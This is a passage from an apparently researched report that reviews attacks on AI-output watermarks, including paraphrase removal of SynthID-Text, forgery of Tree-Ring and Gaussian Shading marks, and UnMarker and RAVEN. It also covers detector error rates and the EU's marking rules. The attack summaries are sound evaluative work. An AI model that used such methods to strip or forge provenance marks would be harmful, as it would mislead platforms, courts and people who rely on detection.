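| SynthID-Text: AUC of 0.7 after paraphrasing | Removal, Jovanović and colleagues | A standard paraphrasing program | Texts of about 1,000 tokens | Removed more than 90% of the time | Only good paraphrases count |
| SynthID-Text: forgery not studied | Forgery, Jovanović and colleagues | 30,000 queries to the model | Texts of about 450 tokens | 4% successful | Only high-quality texts count |
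| Three text watermarks | Removal, Tamim and Khan | A small language model | At most 20 detectable texts | Removed in 98–100% of runs | Meaning similar by an automatic measure |

Detection rates are at an FPR of 1% for Tree-Ring and one in a million for Gaussian Shading. PSNR measures how closely the pixels match the original, and higher is better. At a PSNR of 20, the typical pixel error is a tenth of the full brightness range. The rows for Müller and colleagues give results after 100 steps of the attack. They ran it for up to 150 steps, where success rates were higher, but considered the quality of the forgeries acceptable only up to 100, based on one measure of visible difference.

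### Removing Tree-Ring

The strongest attack by Lin and Juarez reduced detection to barely above the 1% expected by chance. The attack depends on the generator's autoencoder, which developers often take from a public model instead of training their own. With an autoencoder from a different generator, the attack still worked, but it was less effective and damaged the image more. With a third autoencoder, whose compressed form has a different structure, the attack did no better than one on raw pixels.

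Lin and Juarez also found that the detector caught an average of 26% of the marked images across all the attacks they evaluated, compared with 69% after Wen and colleagues' list of edits. This average mixes attackers with different kinds of access, so it has the same weakness as the original average. The 4% figure is more useful to a developer who uses a public autoencoder. A developer with a private autoencoder needs the results for attackers who don't have access to it.

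### Forging a mark from one image

Müller and colleagues tested the kind of forgery described earlier, in which an attacker frames another user by copying the mark from one of that user's images. Their attacker does not have the provider's image generator and uses an older public one instead, whereas Gesny and Giboulot assumed that the attacker had the provider's whole system except the key.

For Gaussian Shading, the forgeries worked on almost every photograph for two of the four generators, and on 94% and 86% of photographs for the other two. In all these cases, the detector also attributed the photograph to the intended user from among 100,000 users. For Tree-Ring, the success rate ranged from 100% on a close relative of the attacker's generator to 20% on FLUX.1, which has a different design.

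These results are more convincing because Müller and colleagues set the Tree-Ring thresholds using 5,000 unmarked images from each generator, choosing the threshold that flagged 1% of them. Each threshold therefore depends on about 50 flagged images, and its true FPR on similar images has a 90% chance of lying between about 0.8% and 1.2%. The thresholds that Lee and Cho set on 100 images are much less precise.

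Tree-Ring's calculated p-values would have been a poor substitute for the counted thresholds. If the calculation were correct, an FPR of 1% would correspond to a p-value of 0.01, but the counted thresholds were between 0.016 and 0.026. The calculation made the detector too strict on these generated images, whereas Gesny and colleagues found it too lenient on real photographs.

Müller and colleagues set the thresholds using generated images but made the forgeries from real photographs, so the photographs could have had a higher false positive rate even before the attack. They checked this for FLUX.1, where the detector flagged none of the 100 photographs before the attack and 20 after 100 steps.

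A threshold high enough to reject forged pictures would also reject many genuinely marked pictures that the provider's own users had slightly edited. After ordinary edits such as compression or added noise, the scores of genuinely marked pictures overlap with those of forgeries.

### Attacks on many watermarks

Kassis and Hengartner's UnMarker uses neither the detector's answers nor a similar image generator, so providers cannot stop it by keeping these secret. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that UnMarker worked more than half the time on different AI models, including ones that use Google's SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature.

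That result disproves any claim that these watermarks survive all attacks, but the headline overstates it. If an attack succeeds 60% of the time, a platform still catches 40% of the altered images, and without access to a detector, the attacker can't tell which ones will pass. Those odds may be good enough for someone who needs one deceptive picture, but for someone running hundreds of fake accounts, detection of 40% of the pictures could expose the whole operation.

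Later attacks have been faster and more successful. MBZUAI's *The watermark that wasn't there* describes RAVEN, an attack its developers tested on 15 image watermarks. Average detection of the marks built into the generation process fell from nearly perfect to about 2%. UnMarker suppressed the marks almost as well but needs around five minutes of computing per image.

### When the attack test is wrong

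Studies that report successful attacks can contain the same kinds of mistakes as studies that report robustness. The watermarking method Gaussian Shading is supposed to encrypt each image's mark with a new random sequence. Müller and colleagues found that two earlier studies had reused one sequence for all images, which gave the marked images a common pattern. Both studies reported successful attacks that exploited this pattern. The attacks failed when Müller and colleagues repeated them on a correct implementation. One attack averages many marked images, and even with 5,000 images, the detector still found every mark.

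The mistake in the two studies came partly from the original description of Gaussian Shading, which did not clearly explain how to manage the keys, although the published program managed them correctly. A provider could make the same mistake, so the results are a useful warning about careless use, but they are not evidence against the watermark as designed.

Failed attacks can be misleading too. One type of attack trains a stand-in for the secret detector, then changes images until the stand-in no longer detects a mark. In an earlier test that used public images as the unmarked examples, Tree-Ring's detector still caught 99% of the attacked images. Müller and colleagues found 75% to 100%, depending on the generator. When Lin and Juarez repeated the earlier test, they found 48%. They report this discrepancy and a smaller one in the other direction, for another published attack that left 5%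 of the marks detectable in its original test and 14% in theirs. Training and implementation evidently matter a great deal, so one team's failure is weak evidence of how the same idea would work for someone else.

### The 846 paraphrase runs

Tamim and Khan tested three text watermarks: the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a variant called Unigram that uses the same green list throughout, and an open-source version of SynthID-Text. They report that, across 846 valid runs, paraphrasing removed the watermark from every detected text marked with either of the first two and from 98.3% of those marked with SynthID-Text.

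These runs used far fewer texts. For each watermark, Tamim and Khan generated two 50-token texts from each of 15 prompts. They paraphrased each text up to 15 times and discarded paraphrases that changed too little or strayed too far from the original meaning. Before any paraphrasing, the detectors missed 70% to 83% of the watermarked texts.

| Watermark | Valid runs | Marked texts | Texts detected before the attack | Runs on detected texts | Runs in which the mark was lost |
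|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 304 | 30 | 9 | 100 | 100 |
| Unigram | 306 | 30 | 5 | 41 | 41 |
| SynthID-Text | 236 | 30 | 6 | 59 | 58 |
| Total | 846 | 90 | 20 | 200 | 199 |

In 646 of the 846 runs, there was no detectable mark to remove, so the headline result is based on the other 200. These come from at least 14 texts, since each text had at most 15 paraphrases, and from at most 20, with no more than nine for any one watermark.

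The survival rate is the share of detectable texts that keep their mark after paraphrasing. If no mark survived in 100 independent texts, the upper confidence bound on this rate would be 3%. With nine texts the bound is 28%, and with the five Unigram texts it is 45%. The bounds for nine and five texts are optimistic, because some of the texts may share a prompt and one small language model paraphrased them all.

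The texts were also unusually easy to attack. If half the vocabulary is green, a text of 50 tokens needs 40 green ones to reach the threshold of z = 4, and even an entirely green text would score only 7.1. A paraphrase that turns a few green tokens red can bring such a text below the threshold. The few texts that passed the threshold probably also had more green tokens than usual by chance, which a paraphrase would not reproduce.

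For SynthID-Text, a watermark counted as "lost" when the detector's result changed from "watermarked" to either "uncertain" or "not watermarked". The published percentages imply that 56 of the 58 removals were changes to "uncertain" and only two were changes to "not watermarked". The detector also returned "uncertain" for 24 of its own 30 unaltered marked texts. It is therefore not useful at this text length and setting, but this is a different problem from weakness against attackers.

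Tamim and Khan acknowledge that their texts are short and their samples small, and they don't count identical reruns as new evidence. Other research also supports their broader conclusion about paraphrasing. Liang, Wang and colleagues tested ten text watermarks against twelve attacks in *Watermark under Fire*. Tamim and Khan report that one paraphrase by ChatGPT brought detection below 30% for all ten. Exceptions to the broader conclusion include the most robust of the agent-designed watermarks that Gloaguen and colleagues tested.

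The legal argument is less convincing. Tamim and Khan imagine a defense lawyer who paraphrases a marked text in court, so that the detector no longer flags it and the prosecution loses its evidence. But the original document still carries its mark. Removing the mark by paraphrasing shows that the detector will miss many AI-generated texts, whereas the value of a positive result depends on how often the detector flags unmarked texts and how easily someone could forge the mark.

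The SynthID-Text detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrases of human-written texts, or 5.4%, which is the study's most relevant result for a court. The study calculates its 95% interval, 3.0% to 9.7%, as if the paraphrases were independent. If several came from the same original, the true uncertainty is larger. A court would also want the rate for human texts that no AI model had paraphrased.

### Existence and rates

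As with false positives, a single counterexample refutes an absolute claim, such as the claim that nobody can remove a watermark without ruining the picture. The tester has to confirm that the detector found the mark before the attack and that the picture is still acceptable afterwards.

The number of successful forgeries needed to show that an attack works depends on the detector's false positive rate (FPR). If the FPR is one in a million, the chance of any false flag among 100 untouched photographs is 1 in 10,000, so one successful forgery on a photograph chosen in advance is strong evidence. At an FPR of 1%, three or more of 100 untouched photographs would be flagged 8% of the time. Three apparent forgeries would therefore be weak evidence, but the 20 that Müller and colleagues found on FLUX.1 are far more than chance would produce.

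Estimating how often an attack succeeds takes a larger and more representative sample. On FLUX.1, the attack succeeded 20 times in 100, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%. The same attack succeeded on 78% to 100% of the photographs for the other three generators, so the FLUX.1 interval can't be used to predict the success rate on a fifth generator. A provider needs attack results for its own generator, settings and typical pictures.

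Success rates also depend on how testers count attempts. In a second forgery attack, Müller and colleagues generated new pictures that carried a copied mark. For Gaussian Shading on FLUX.1, one attempt per image worked on 66% of 1,000 images. In a version with nine attempts per image, at least one worked on 88% of 100 images. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would have worked on more than 99.9% of them. Repeated attempts evidently keep failing on some images, so testers can't calculate the success rate for several attempts from the rate for one. The 88% also applies only to attackers with access to the detector, because they need to check which of the nine pictures passes.

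### What defenders can say

Defenders often reply that an attack needs unrealistic access, and sometimes they are right. The averaging attack on Tree-Ring works well with thousands of images that carry the same mark, and a provider can prevent this reuse by varying the marks. The attack by Lin and Juarez is much less effective when the autoencoder is private. But attacks have tended to need less access over time. Müller and colleagues needed one marked image where the averaging attack used up to 5,000, and UnMarker needs no information about the watermark. A provider that relies on attackers lacking access should say which component has to stay secret and test what happens if it leaks.

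Another reply is that attacks damage the content. In the tests by Müller and colleagues, small faces and lettering changed noticeably, and the low PSNR values reflect shifted edges. The researchers could protect chosen areas from change, which reduces the problem for forgeries. How much the damage matters depends on the attacker's purpose. A photographer who wants a perfect copy would reject many of these pictures, but someone who sees a fake news photograph on a phone has no original to compare it with.

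Developers can also repair a watermark. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) explains that Tree-Ring's rings shift the generated images systematically, which makes the mark easy to detect but also lets attackers learn the shift. An undetectable watermark avoids this, but the sign-flipping attack described earlier can still remove it. *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that this attack needs up to 15 times less distortion than random noise. As a defense, it proposed the secret rotation that Lee and Chang broke a year later. The proof behind the rotation was still correct, but it assumed a weaker attacker than theirs.

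The best evidence that a watermark can resist forgery comes from tests of SynthID-Text. Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich used an attack that learns a watermark's patterns from a model's replies and had succeeded more than 80% of the time against leading green-list watermarks. They added SynthID-Text's features one by one to see which helped. Making each token choice depend on more of the preceding tokens reduced the success rate to 15%. Adding Google's method of choosing among candidate tokens reduced it to 9%, and then switching the watermark off for repeated contexts reduced it to 4%. They counted a forgery as successful only if another AI model rated the text as high-quality and the detector identified it as watermarked at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

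A separate test checks for traces of the attack to distinguish forged texts from genuinely marked ones. In 2,000 forgery attempts, it detected these traces with high reliability when it had enough text, and its measured false positive rate matched the calculated one. An attacker would therefore have to pass two tests instead of one.

The longer context that makes SynthID-Text hard to forge also makes it easy to remove, as it does for green-list watermarks. An ordinary paraphrasing program removed the watermark more than 90% of the time. On two older green-list watermarks, the same program succeeded only 2% and 26% of the time, although an attacker who first learned their patterns could raise those rates to 90% and 85%. SynthID-Text may therefore suit a company worried about false attribution better than a school worried about students who paraphrase AI essays, which would have reason to prefer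 one of the older watermarks.

### An unbroken record

Jovanović and colleagues used their existing forgery attack without tailoring it to SynthID-Text, and they suggest that a tailored attack or a much larger budget might do better. The 4% is therefore not an upper limit on what attackers can achieve.

The formula for a test without errors shows how little a few failed attacks prove. Suppose teams chosen at random from all those able to try attack a watermark and fail. After one failure, up to 95% of the teams in that pool might still be able to break it. The bound is 63% after three failures and 26% after ten. Real teams also read the same papers and try similar ideas, so ten failures may be weaker evidence than ten independent ones. And once a single team succeeds and publishes its program, others can use it to break the watermark too.

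In a later paper, *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang prove a weakness in one of SynthID-Text's scoring methods, the mean score, and report a new kind of attack that breaks the watermark completely. Jovanović and colleagues had used a different score, the weighted mean, so neither result shows how well the other version would resist attack.

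The absence of a successful attack is stronger evidence that a watermark is robust if many capable people had a reason to attack it and enough access to try. Tree-Ring was still a prototype when Lin and Juarez attacked it, so few people outside research had any reason to remove its marks. Contests such as the one at NeurIPS give researchers a reason to attack a watermark before it is widely used, and they can record failed attempts that would otherwise go unpublished.

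## What is known about watermarks already in use

Google's SynthID has long been in use outside the laboratory. Gowal and colleagues reported in October 2025 that it had marked over ten billion images and video frames. Google's own count was above 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026), and above 180 billion pieces of content by October, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

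These numbers are evidence that Google can add a mark with little computation and without spoiling its products, but not that the error rate is low. The count covers only marked items, so it can't be used to calculate a false positive rate (FPR), which is measured on unmarked ones. It also doesn't give a true positive rate (TPR), which is measured by running marked items through the detector, ideally after the cropping and compression that pictures undergo online. The total would still be 180 billion if 1% of the items had lost their marks.

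### Twenty million replies from Gemini

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthID-Text, the watermark in the replies of Google's chatbot Gemini. SynthID-Text picks each token by a knockout tournament. A secret key and the previous four tokens seed a series of random functions, each of which gives every token a 0 or a 1. The language model proposes candidates in its usual way, and the software pairs them at random. In each pair, the token with the higher value under the first function advances, with ties broken at random. The winners meet again under the second function, and so on until one token is left. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. The simplest detector recalculates all the values for a text and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text somewhat more.

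Before watermarking all of Gemini's replies, Google sent a random share of users' queries to a model with the watermark and an equal number to the same model without it. Dathathri and colleagues analyzed about 20 million replies from the two groups. Users' thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and their thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

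This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make Gemini's replies noticeably worse. Both rates are shares of the ratings users gave, so if most users rated nothing, the effective sample is much smaller than 20 million. In a separate test, Google's open model Gemma answered 3,000 questions with and without the watermark, and raters who compared the answers showed no significant preference.

The Gemini experiment measured the quality of the replies but not the detector's errors, though it could have measured both. About ten million of the replies had no watermark. If the detector had flagged none of them, the upper bound on its false positive rate for such replies would have been 3 in ten million. Measuring the rate for human writing would still have required a separate test.

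The detection figures in the paper come from a much smaller test on two Gemma models and one Mistral model. The models answered questions from ELI5, a collection of questions that call for several sentences of explanation. Human answers to 10,000 of these questions served as the unwatermarked examples. Dathathri and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of the human answers scored above it, then counted how many watermarked answers scored above it.

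The researchers set the false positive rate (FPR) in this test at 1%, so the test can't show that a lower rate is achievable. At 1%, about 100 human answers determine the threshold. That is plenty for comparing SynthID-Text with other watermarks, which was the aim, but at an FPR of 0.01% a single answer would determine the threshold. The tests at a fixed length, such as 200 tokens, used only answers longer than that, which left fewer human answers.

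Dathathri and colleagues also describe a detector that abstains when it is unsure, which let them hold the true positive rate at 95% and the false positive rate at 1%. Nearly any detector can look accurate if it can skip the hard cases, so they also report the share of texts on which it abstained.

Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledges that confidence in the watermark drops sharply when someone thoroughly rewrites or translates a text. The watermark is also weaker in answers to factual questions, where the model has little choice of words.

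The attacks described earlier, by Jovanović and colleagues and by Omidi and colleagues, targeted versions of the detector that average the token values. The detection figures from Dathathri and colleagues depend on a different scoring method, which is trained on examples of marked and unmarked text. None of these results is an error rate for the detector that Google uses.

### One threshold for every edit

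Gowal and colleagues set a higher standard of evidence for image watermarks than most of their competitors. They reject simulated false positive rates and object to setting a separate threshold for each kind of edit.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 1,000 unmarked pictures scores above 5 after compression and one in 1,000 scores above 8 after rotation. A marked picture that scores 7 after compression would pass a separate threshold set for compressed pictures. But a detector in use doesn't know what has happened to a picture, so it needs one threshold for all of them. If that threshold is 8, the detector misses the marked picture. Gowal and colleagues argue that earlier papers neglected the need for a single threshold and so made their watermarks look more robust than they were.

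Their own test used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and 30 kinds of edit, including rotation, compression, photo filters and added text. For each watermark, they set one threshold that gave an average FPR of 0.1% over the most severe version of every edit. The table shows the TPR at that threshold for their system and two of its competitors, Meta's WAM and the older StegaStamp.

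| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All 30, random strength | 99.98% | 91% | 72% |
| All 30, most severe | 99.72% | 83% | 67% |
| Combined edits, most severe | 98% | 56% | 27% |
| Spatial edits such as rotation, most severe | 99.97% | 76% | 16% |

The TPRs in the table are for SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partner companies. Google watermarked the ten billion images with the version it uses in its own services. The two may perform similarly, but a reader can't infer the error rates of one from a test of the other.

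SynthID-O is clearly the most robust watermark in this test. But Google chose the edits and probably trained its system on similar ones, so the lead might be smaller on edits that someone else chose. The edits also represent everyday use, and even the "most severe" setting involves no attacker.

The FPR needs as much scrutiny as the TPR, because an average of 0.1% over 30 edits could mean an FPR of 3% for one edit and zero for the others. The number of independent negatives is also uncertain. If each photograph appears once with each edit, there are 300,000 unmarked results, about 300 of them above the threshold. But if the same few photographs score high after every edit, only about ten photographs determine the threshold, and the true FPR has a 90% chance of lying between roughly 0.05% and 0.16%.

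That is still a respectable measurement of a rate near 0.1%, but it does not show how the system performs at the much lower rates needed to check most of the web. At those rates, a stricter threshold would probably catch fewer marked pictures.

Gowal and colleagues tested on photographs because realistic pictures are the most likely source of misinformation. But they warn that logos, pixel art, sparse drawings and black-and-white images are common at internet scale and rare in standard datasets. Some of these are hard to watermark invisibly, and in others the watermark is fragile. A test on ImageNet leaves the error rates for such pictures largely unknown.

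Google can update its watermark decoder at any time, but it can't change the marks in pictures already online. Gowal and colleagues therefore expect that their detector will eventually have to check for several versions of the watermark. Each version adds a chance of a false positive, just as each extra user key does. With five versions and an FPR of 0.1% for each, the overall FPR could be as high as 0.5%.

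### Conformal p-values

To avoid assumptions about how scores are distributed, Gowal and colleagues favor conformal p-values, which depend only on ranking. The developer first collects n unmarked pictures, called the calibration set, and scores them all with the decoder. When a new picture arrives, the decoder scores it as well, and the software counts how many calibration pictures scored at least as high. If that number is r, the p-value is:

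p = (1 + r) / (n + 1)

With 999 calibration pictures, four of which score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

The formula works because, if the new picture is unmarked and comes from the same source as the calibration pictures, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of landing in the top five of 1,000 is therefore 0.5%, whatever the distribution of scores. A detector that flags every picture with a p-value of α or less has an average FPR of at most α.

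The p-value is smallest when r is zero, where it equals 1/(n + 1). With 10,000 calibration pictures, even a perfectly preserved watermark gets a p-value of about 1 in 10,000, so a detector with a threshold of one in a million would never flag anything. Using conformal p-values therefore requires about as many negatives as counting errors does.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. The FPR for a particular set can be well above that average, as with the thresholds that Lee and Cho set on 100 images, and a provider with such a set will have the higher FPR until it replaces the set.

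Gowal and colleagues calculate a second p-value from a calibration set of watermarked pictures by counting how many score as low as the new picture. With both p-values, the software can label the new picture "marked" or "unmarked", or abstain if the evidence is unclear. Developers can make the calibration set more realistic by adding edited copies of its pictures. Adding them raises the guaranteed limit on the false positive rate from α to 2α, though Gowal and colleagues report that they never saw this increase in practice.

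The method's guarantee does not cover pictures that differ from the calibration set, so a provider that calibrates on photographs has no guarantee for logos. The provider can add logos to the set without retraining the decoder, which is one of the method's practical advantages.

### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text. *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* (Bergmann, 2026) describes the mark as imperceptible changes to how Claude chooses words. By December 2026, the list of supported models in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* had grown to 19, from the old Opus 3 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The mark applies worldwide, including when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The mark may be unreliable for six of the older models if a developer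 changes the settings that control how random the word choice is.

Anthropic doesn't give a false positive rate or a true positive rate for this watermark. It warns that very short passages may not contain enough signal, but doesn't specify how short. It also warns that heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can remove the mark. It says the mark doesn't affect quality, but doesn't report a test like the one on Gemini. It plans to publish more technical guidance.

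The detector is in private preview. Organizations that can apply for access include regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, educational organizations and independent researchers, in line with Anthropic's commitments under an EU code of practice. Some business customers can also use it on their own Claude output. Anyone can check the separate, signed label that Claude attaches to files, but the label is metadata and is lost in a screenshot.

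An approved researcher could begin to estimate the missing FPR by running the detector on text older than any Claude watermark, such as the roughly 19,500 early admissions essays from the study by Isley and colleagues. If the detector flagged none of them, the upper bound on its FPR for such essays would be about 0.015%.

Even with a false positive rate of zero, the detector couldn't show who wrote a text. Anthropic points out that people use Claude to proofread, translate and summarize, and that the result can carry a watermark even when the ideas and much of the text came from someone else. If the rules allow proofreading with Claude, a flag on an essay that it only proofread can therefore lead to a false accusation, as with GPTZero and Pangram.

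### Public portals and private detectors

Since October 7, 2026, anyone has been able to upload a photo, video or audio file to Google's SynthID Detector website, which had been limited to selected testers for over a year (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). The site detects watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Google also offers checks for its own watermarks in Gemini, Search and Chrome, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

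Simons writes that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. Whether a positive result deserves that much confidence depends on the FPR and on the share of uploaded pictures that carry a mark. Suppose 1% carry one and the detector catches all of them. At an FPR of 0.1%, about 9% of its positive results would be false. At an FPR of one in a million, about 0.01% would be false. The mark also appears on pictures that people only edited with AI.

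Outsiders can use the SynthID Detector portal to count false positives, but only slowly, because it bars bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Files from before August 2023, when Google announced SynthID, would make good negatives. At one upload a minute, testing 3,000 of them would take 50 hours and could support a claim that the false positive rate is below 0.1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a million would require three million files and almost six years of continuous uploading.

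Google has a good reason to restrict access to its detector, because someone with unlimited access can keep altering a marked picture until a version passes, or train a substitute detector and attack that. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks through a query interface too expensive to run at scale. They list query limits among the possible defenses. Such limits would make Lee and Chang's attack on a different watermark impractical, since it took 268 million queries. They would not stop UnMarker, which removes marks without using a detector.

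Secrecy makes a watermark's claimed error rates harder to check. *The Stable Signature* reported over 90% accuracy in detecting pictures cropped to a tenth of their content, at a calculated false positive rate below one in a million. Because the code for Stable Signature, TrustMark and VideoSeal is public, Gesny and colleagues could find and correct the errors in all three calculated false positive rates. Nobody could do the same for SynthID through a website that bars bulk queries.

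However, measuring a detector's false positive rate and attacking a watermark require different kinds of access. An attacker needs a separate result for each altered copy of a marked picture, while the false positive rate requires only the number of pictures flagged in a large unmarked set. A provider could run the detector on such a set and publish that number, which would give attackers almost no help. The risk of attacks therefore justifies limiting queries, but it doesn't justify withholding error rates.

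## What evidence should be required

Google and Anthropic have not published error rates for the watermark detectors they run. European law now requires companies like these to make their AI output detectable, but it sets no limit on how often a detector may be wrong. Biometrics and forensic science faced the same problem earlier, and their testing rules show what a stricter standard could look like.

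### Article 50(2) and the Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on their output and make it detectable as AI-generated. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The marks and detectors must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible".

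The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the law. By 18 November, the Commission had listed 103 signatories to the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table shows the four measures that are most relevant to evidence.

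| Measure | What signatories have to do | What they can decide themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, marking | Use two kinds of mark for most content, or prove that an alternative works at least as well | How to test the alternative, until recognized benchmarks exist |
| 3.2, reliability | Demonstrate low error rates on varied samples, if possible ones not used in development | How low the rates should be, and how many samples to test |
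| 3.3, robustness | Test detection after ordinary edits and after malicious copying, removal or alteration of marks | Which attacks are plausible, and how much effort to put into them |
| 4.2, testing | Test before release and regularly afterwards, in realistic conditions | Which benchmark to use, and whether to involve outside experts |

None of these measures sets a sample size, a maximum error rate or a confidence interval. The Code does contain exact numbers on other matters, such as the rule that only signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use of their detectors. A company that tested its detector on 200 unmarked texts without a false positive could report a "low error rate", and so could a company that tested three million. The authorities can review the internal tests and might reject the smaller one, but the Code contains no numerical threshold they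 could cite.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) also define reliability and robustness without numbers. Reliability means accuracy in normal conditions, and robustness means accuracy after common alterations and attacks. Providers may take cost into account, and the Commission doesn't expect them to use research that is still experimental.

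The European Commission's first draft of the Code, from December 2025, named false positive and false negative rates as measures of reliability and would have required signatories to show low rates on human-authored content. The final version instead refers to "error rates" and "other content", which may include the output of other AI systems. A company could therefore test a text watermark mainly on other chatbots' replies and learn little about its false positive rate on human writing.

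Some companies wanted the rules to be looser still. In its comments on the second draft, Google argued that the metrics should be examples, because marking technology is changing fast and the Code covers very different settings. It also called resistance to attacks "impractical to use as a metric", since no machine learning system can guarantee it. The argument for flexibility is a good reason not to impose one error limit on pictures, speech and text, but a weaker reason to leave out confidence intervals, which work with any error rate. An attack test can report how often a particular attack succeeded, and with what access and resources, without guaranteeing resistance.

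The Code's rules on access may prove more useful than its rules on testing. Signatories must give independent researchers free use of their detectors, "without any restriction on the volume of requests". Google's public portal bars bulk queries, but a researcher with such access could run the detector on three million old photographs and count the false positives. It is unclear how much access researchers will get, because the European Commission's final text also encourages signatories to limit request rates as a defense against attackers.

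### Detection without a mark

In the Code, "forensic detection" means methods that don't rely on a mark, such as AI-text and deepfake detectors. The first draft would have required it from many developers of generative models. The final version makes it optional because, according to Measure 2.2, such methods "were not deemed mature enough" to meet the law's requirements.

That judgment fits much of the evidence. Deepfake detectors did far worse on media in circulation than on benchmarks, and free AI-text detectors were useless on Kazakh. It fits less well with English prose of several hundred words, where independent researchers have counted Pangram's and GPTZero's false positives on thousands of essays. But the law also requires detectors to withstand alterations, and a low false positive rate doesn't show that they can.

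Article 50(2) applies to providers of generative AI. A company that only sells a detector can sign the Code but doesn't have to, so a university that buys the detector can't assume anyone has held it to these rules.

### Biometrics, forensic science and computer security

The current international standard for biometric testing is ISO's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021). Testers who follow it decide which system, use, environment and population they want to evaluate before they choose the test data. For tests on stored samples, the standard requires, as Mansfield and Wayman do, that the developers have not seen the data.

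The ISO standard doesn't set a maximum error rate. The contents list from the German standards body DIN marks the annex with the rule of three and the rule of 30 as "informative", which means it is only guidance. The standard also doesn't cover people who deliberately try to fool the system, so copying it for AI detectors would provide good rules for ordinary errors but none for attackers.

Forensic science is a closer parallel, because a false positive can help convict someone. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed methods such as fingerprint and firearm comparison for the White House. The council called for "black-box" studies, in which researchers give examiners samples whose true source is known and count the wrong answers, regardless of how the examiners reached them.

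PCAST also wanted courts to hear the upper bound on the error rate. The legal scholar David Kaye quotes its figures for firearms, an estimated error rate of 1 in 66 with a 95% limit of 1 in 46. The gap between those numbers implies that the study found only about 20 errors. For fingerprints, the upper bound was 1 in 306 in an FBI study and 1 in 18 in another crime laboratory's study, according to the Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics*. These bounds differ 17-fold for nominally the same method, so a single study would have been a poor guide to fingerprint evidence in general, however narrow its interval.

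Unlike the biometric standard, PCAST set a limit. It considered a method scientifically unreliable if examiners wrongly declared a match as often as 1 time in 20. *The Source and Soundness of PCAST's 5% Rule* (2017) criticizes the council for barely explaining where this figure came from. A 5% limit would be far too lenient for checking every essay at a university, but the criticism applies to any number a regulator might choose instead.

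*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2022) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls, including unrepresentative samples, wrong labels, test data that leaks into training, neglected base rates and unrealistic assumptions about attackers. Every paper had at least three. Most of these pitfalls have also appeared in tests of AI detectors, which suggests that they are ordinary failures of method that a standard could address.

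*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, a 2024 report from the US standards agency NIST, surveyed marking and detection techniques but set no required error rate. NIST has also run evaluations in which some teams submit AI generators and others try to detect their output. These tests could become the recognized benchmarks that the Code lacks, provided they include enough human-made items to measure low false positive rates.

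### Counting errors on a large set

PCAST held that only a count of errors in realistic tests can establish a forensic method's error rate. Gowal and colleagues take a similar view of image watermarks.

The best argument for counting false positives is that the count includes those with causes nobody has thought of. A wrong statistical assumption, a bug in the detector or a bad file converter all produce false positives, and the count includes them if the test runs the whole system. Outsiders can also do the counting, because it doesn't require access to the detector's design.

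The main objection is that a count applies only to the kind of content in the test. Opace (2026), a small vendor, claimed that a set of rules for detecting AI text had produced no false positives on 169 human documents, which puts the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate at 1.8%. But 76% of the human text in the test collection was encyclopedia entries or answers to questions, which the rules rarely flag. On more representative long-form writing, the rules flagged about one human document in four, and Opace withdrew the claim.

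### Accepting a calculation with a smaller check

Gesny and colleagues argue that a detector for billions of images needs a false positive rate too low to measure by counting errors, so developers have to calculate it. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, supports a more cautious version of this argument. He gives more weight to tests than to theory, but because nobody can test a detector in every situation, he treats a theoretical guarantee as additional evidence once tests have confirmed it.

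A fairly small test set can be enough to check a watermark's p-values at higher error rates. If the p-values are correct, 10,000 independent unmarked texts should produce about 100 p-values below 0.01, give or take 20, and about 10 below 0.001, give or take 6. In the earlier example where every pair of tokens appeared twice, about 500 texts would fall below 0.01 instead of 100, so the tester would notice the error immediately. Confirming a rate of one in a million by counting alone would take 3 million texts.

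A calculation can pass this check and still fail on rare items, such as the page of dots. So a check on 10,000 ordinary texts is enough only if the developer can also explain why unusual texts can't make the calculation fail, for example because the detector scores each combination of tokens only once. The tester should also include the key the provider actually uses.

None of this helps with AI-text or deepfake detectors, which have no secret key.

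### Setting the limit by use

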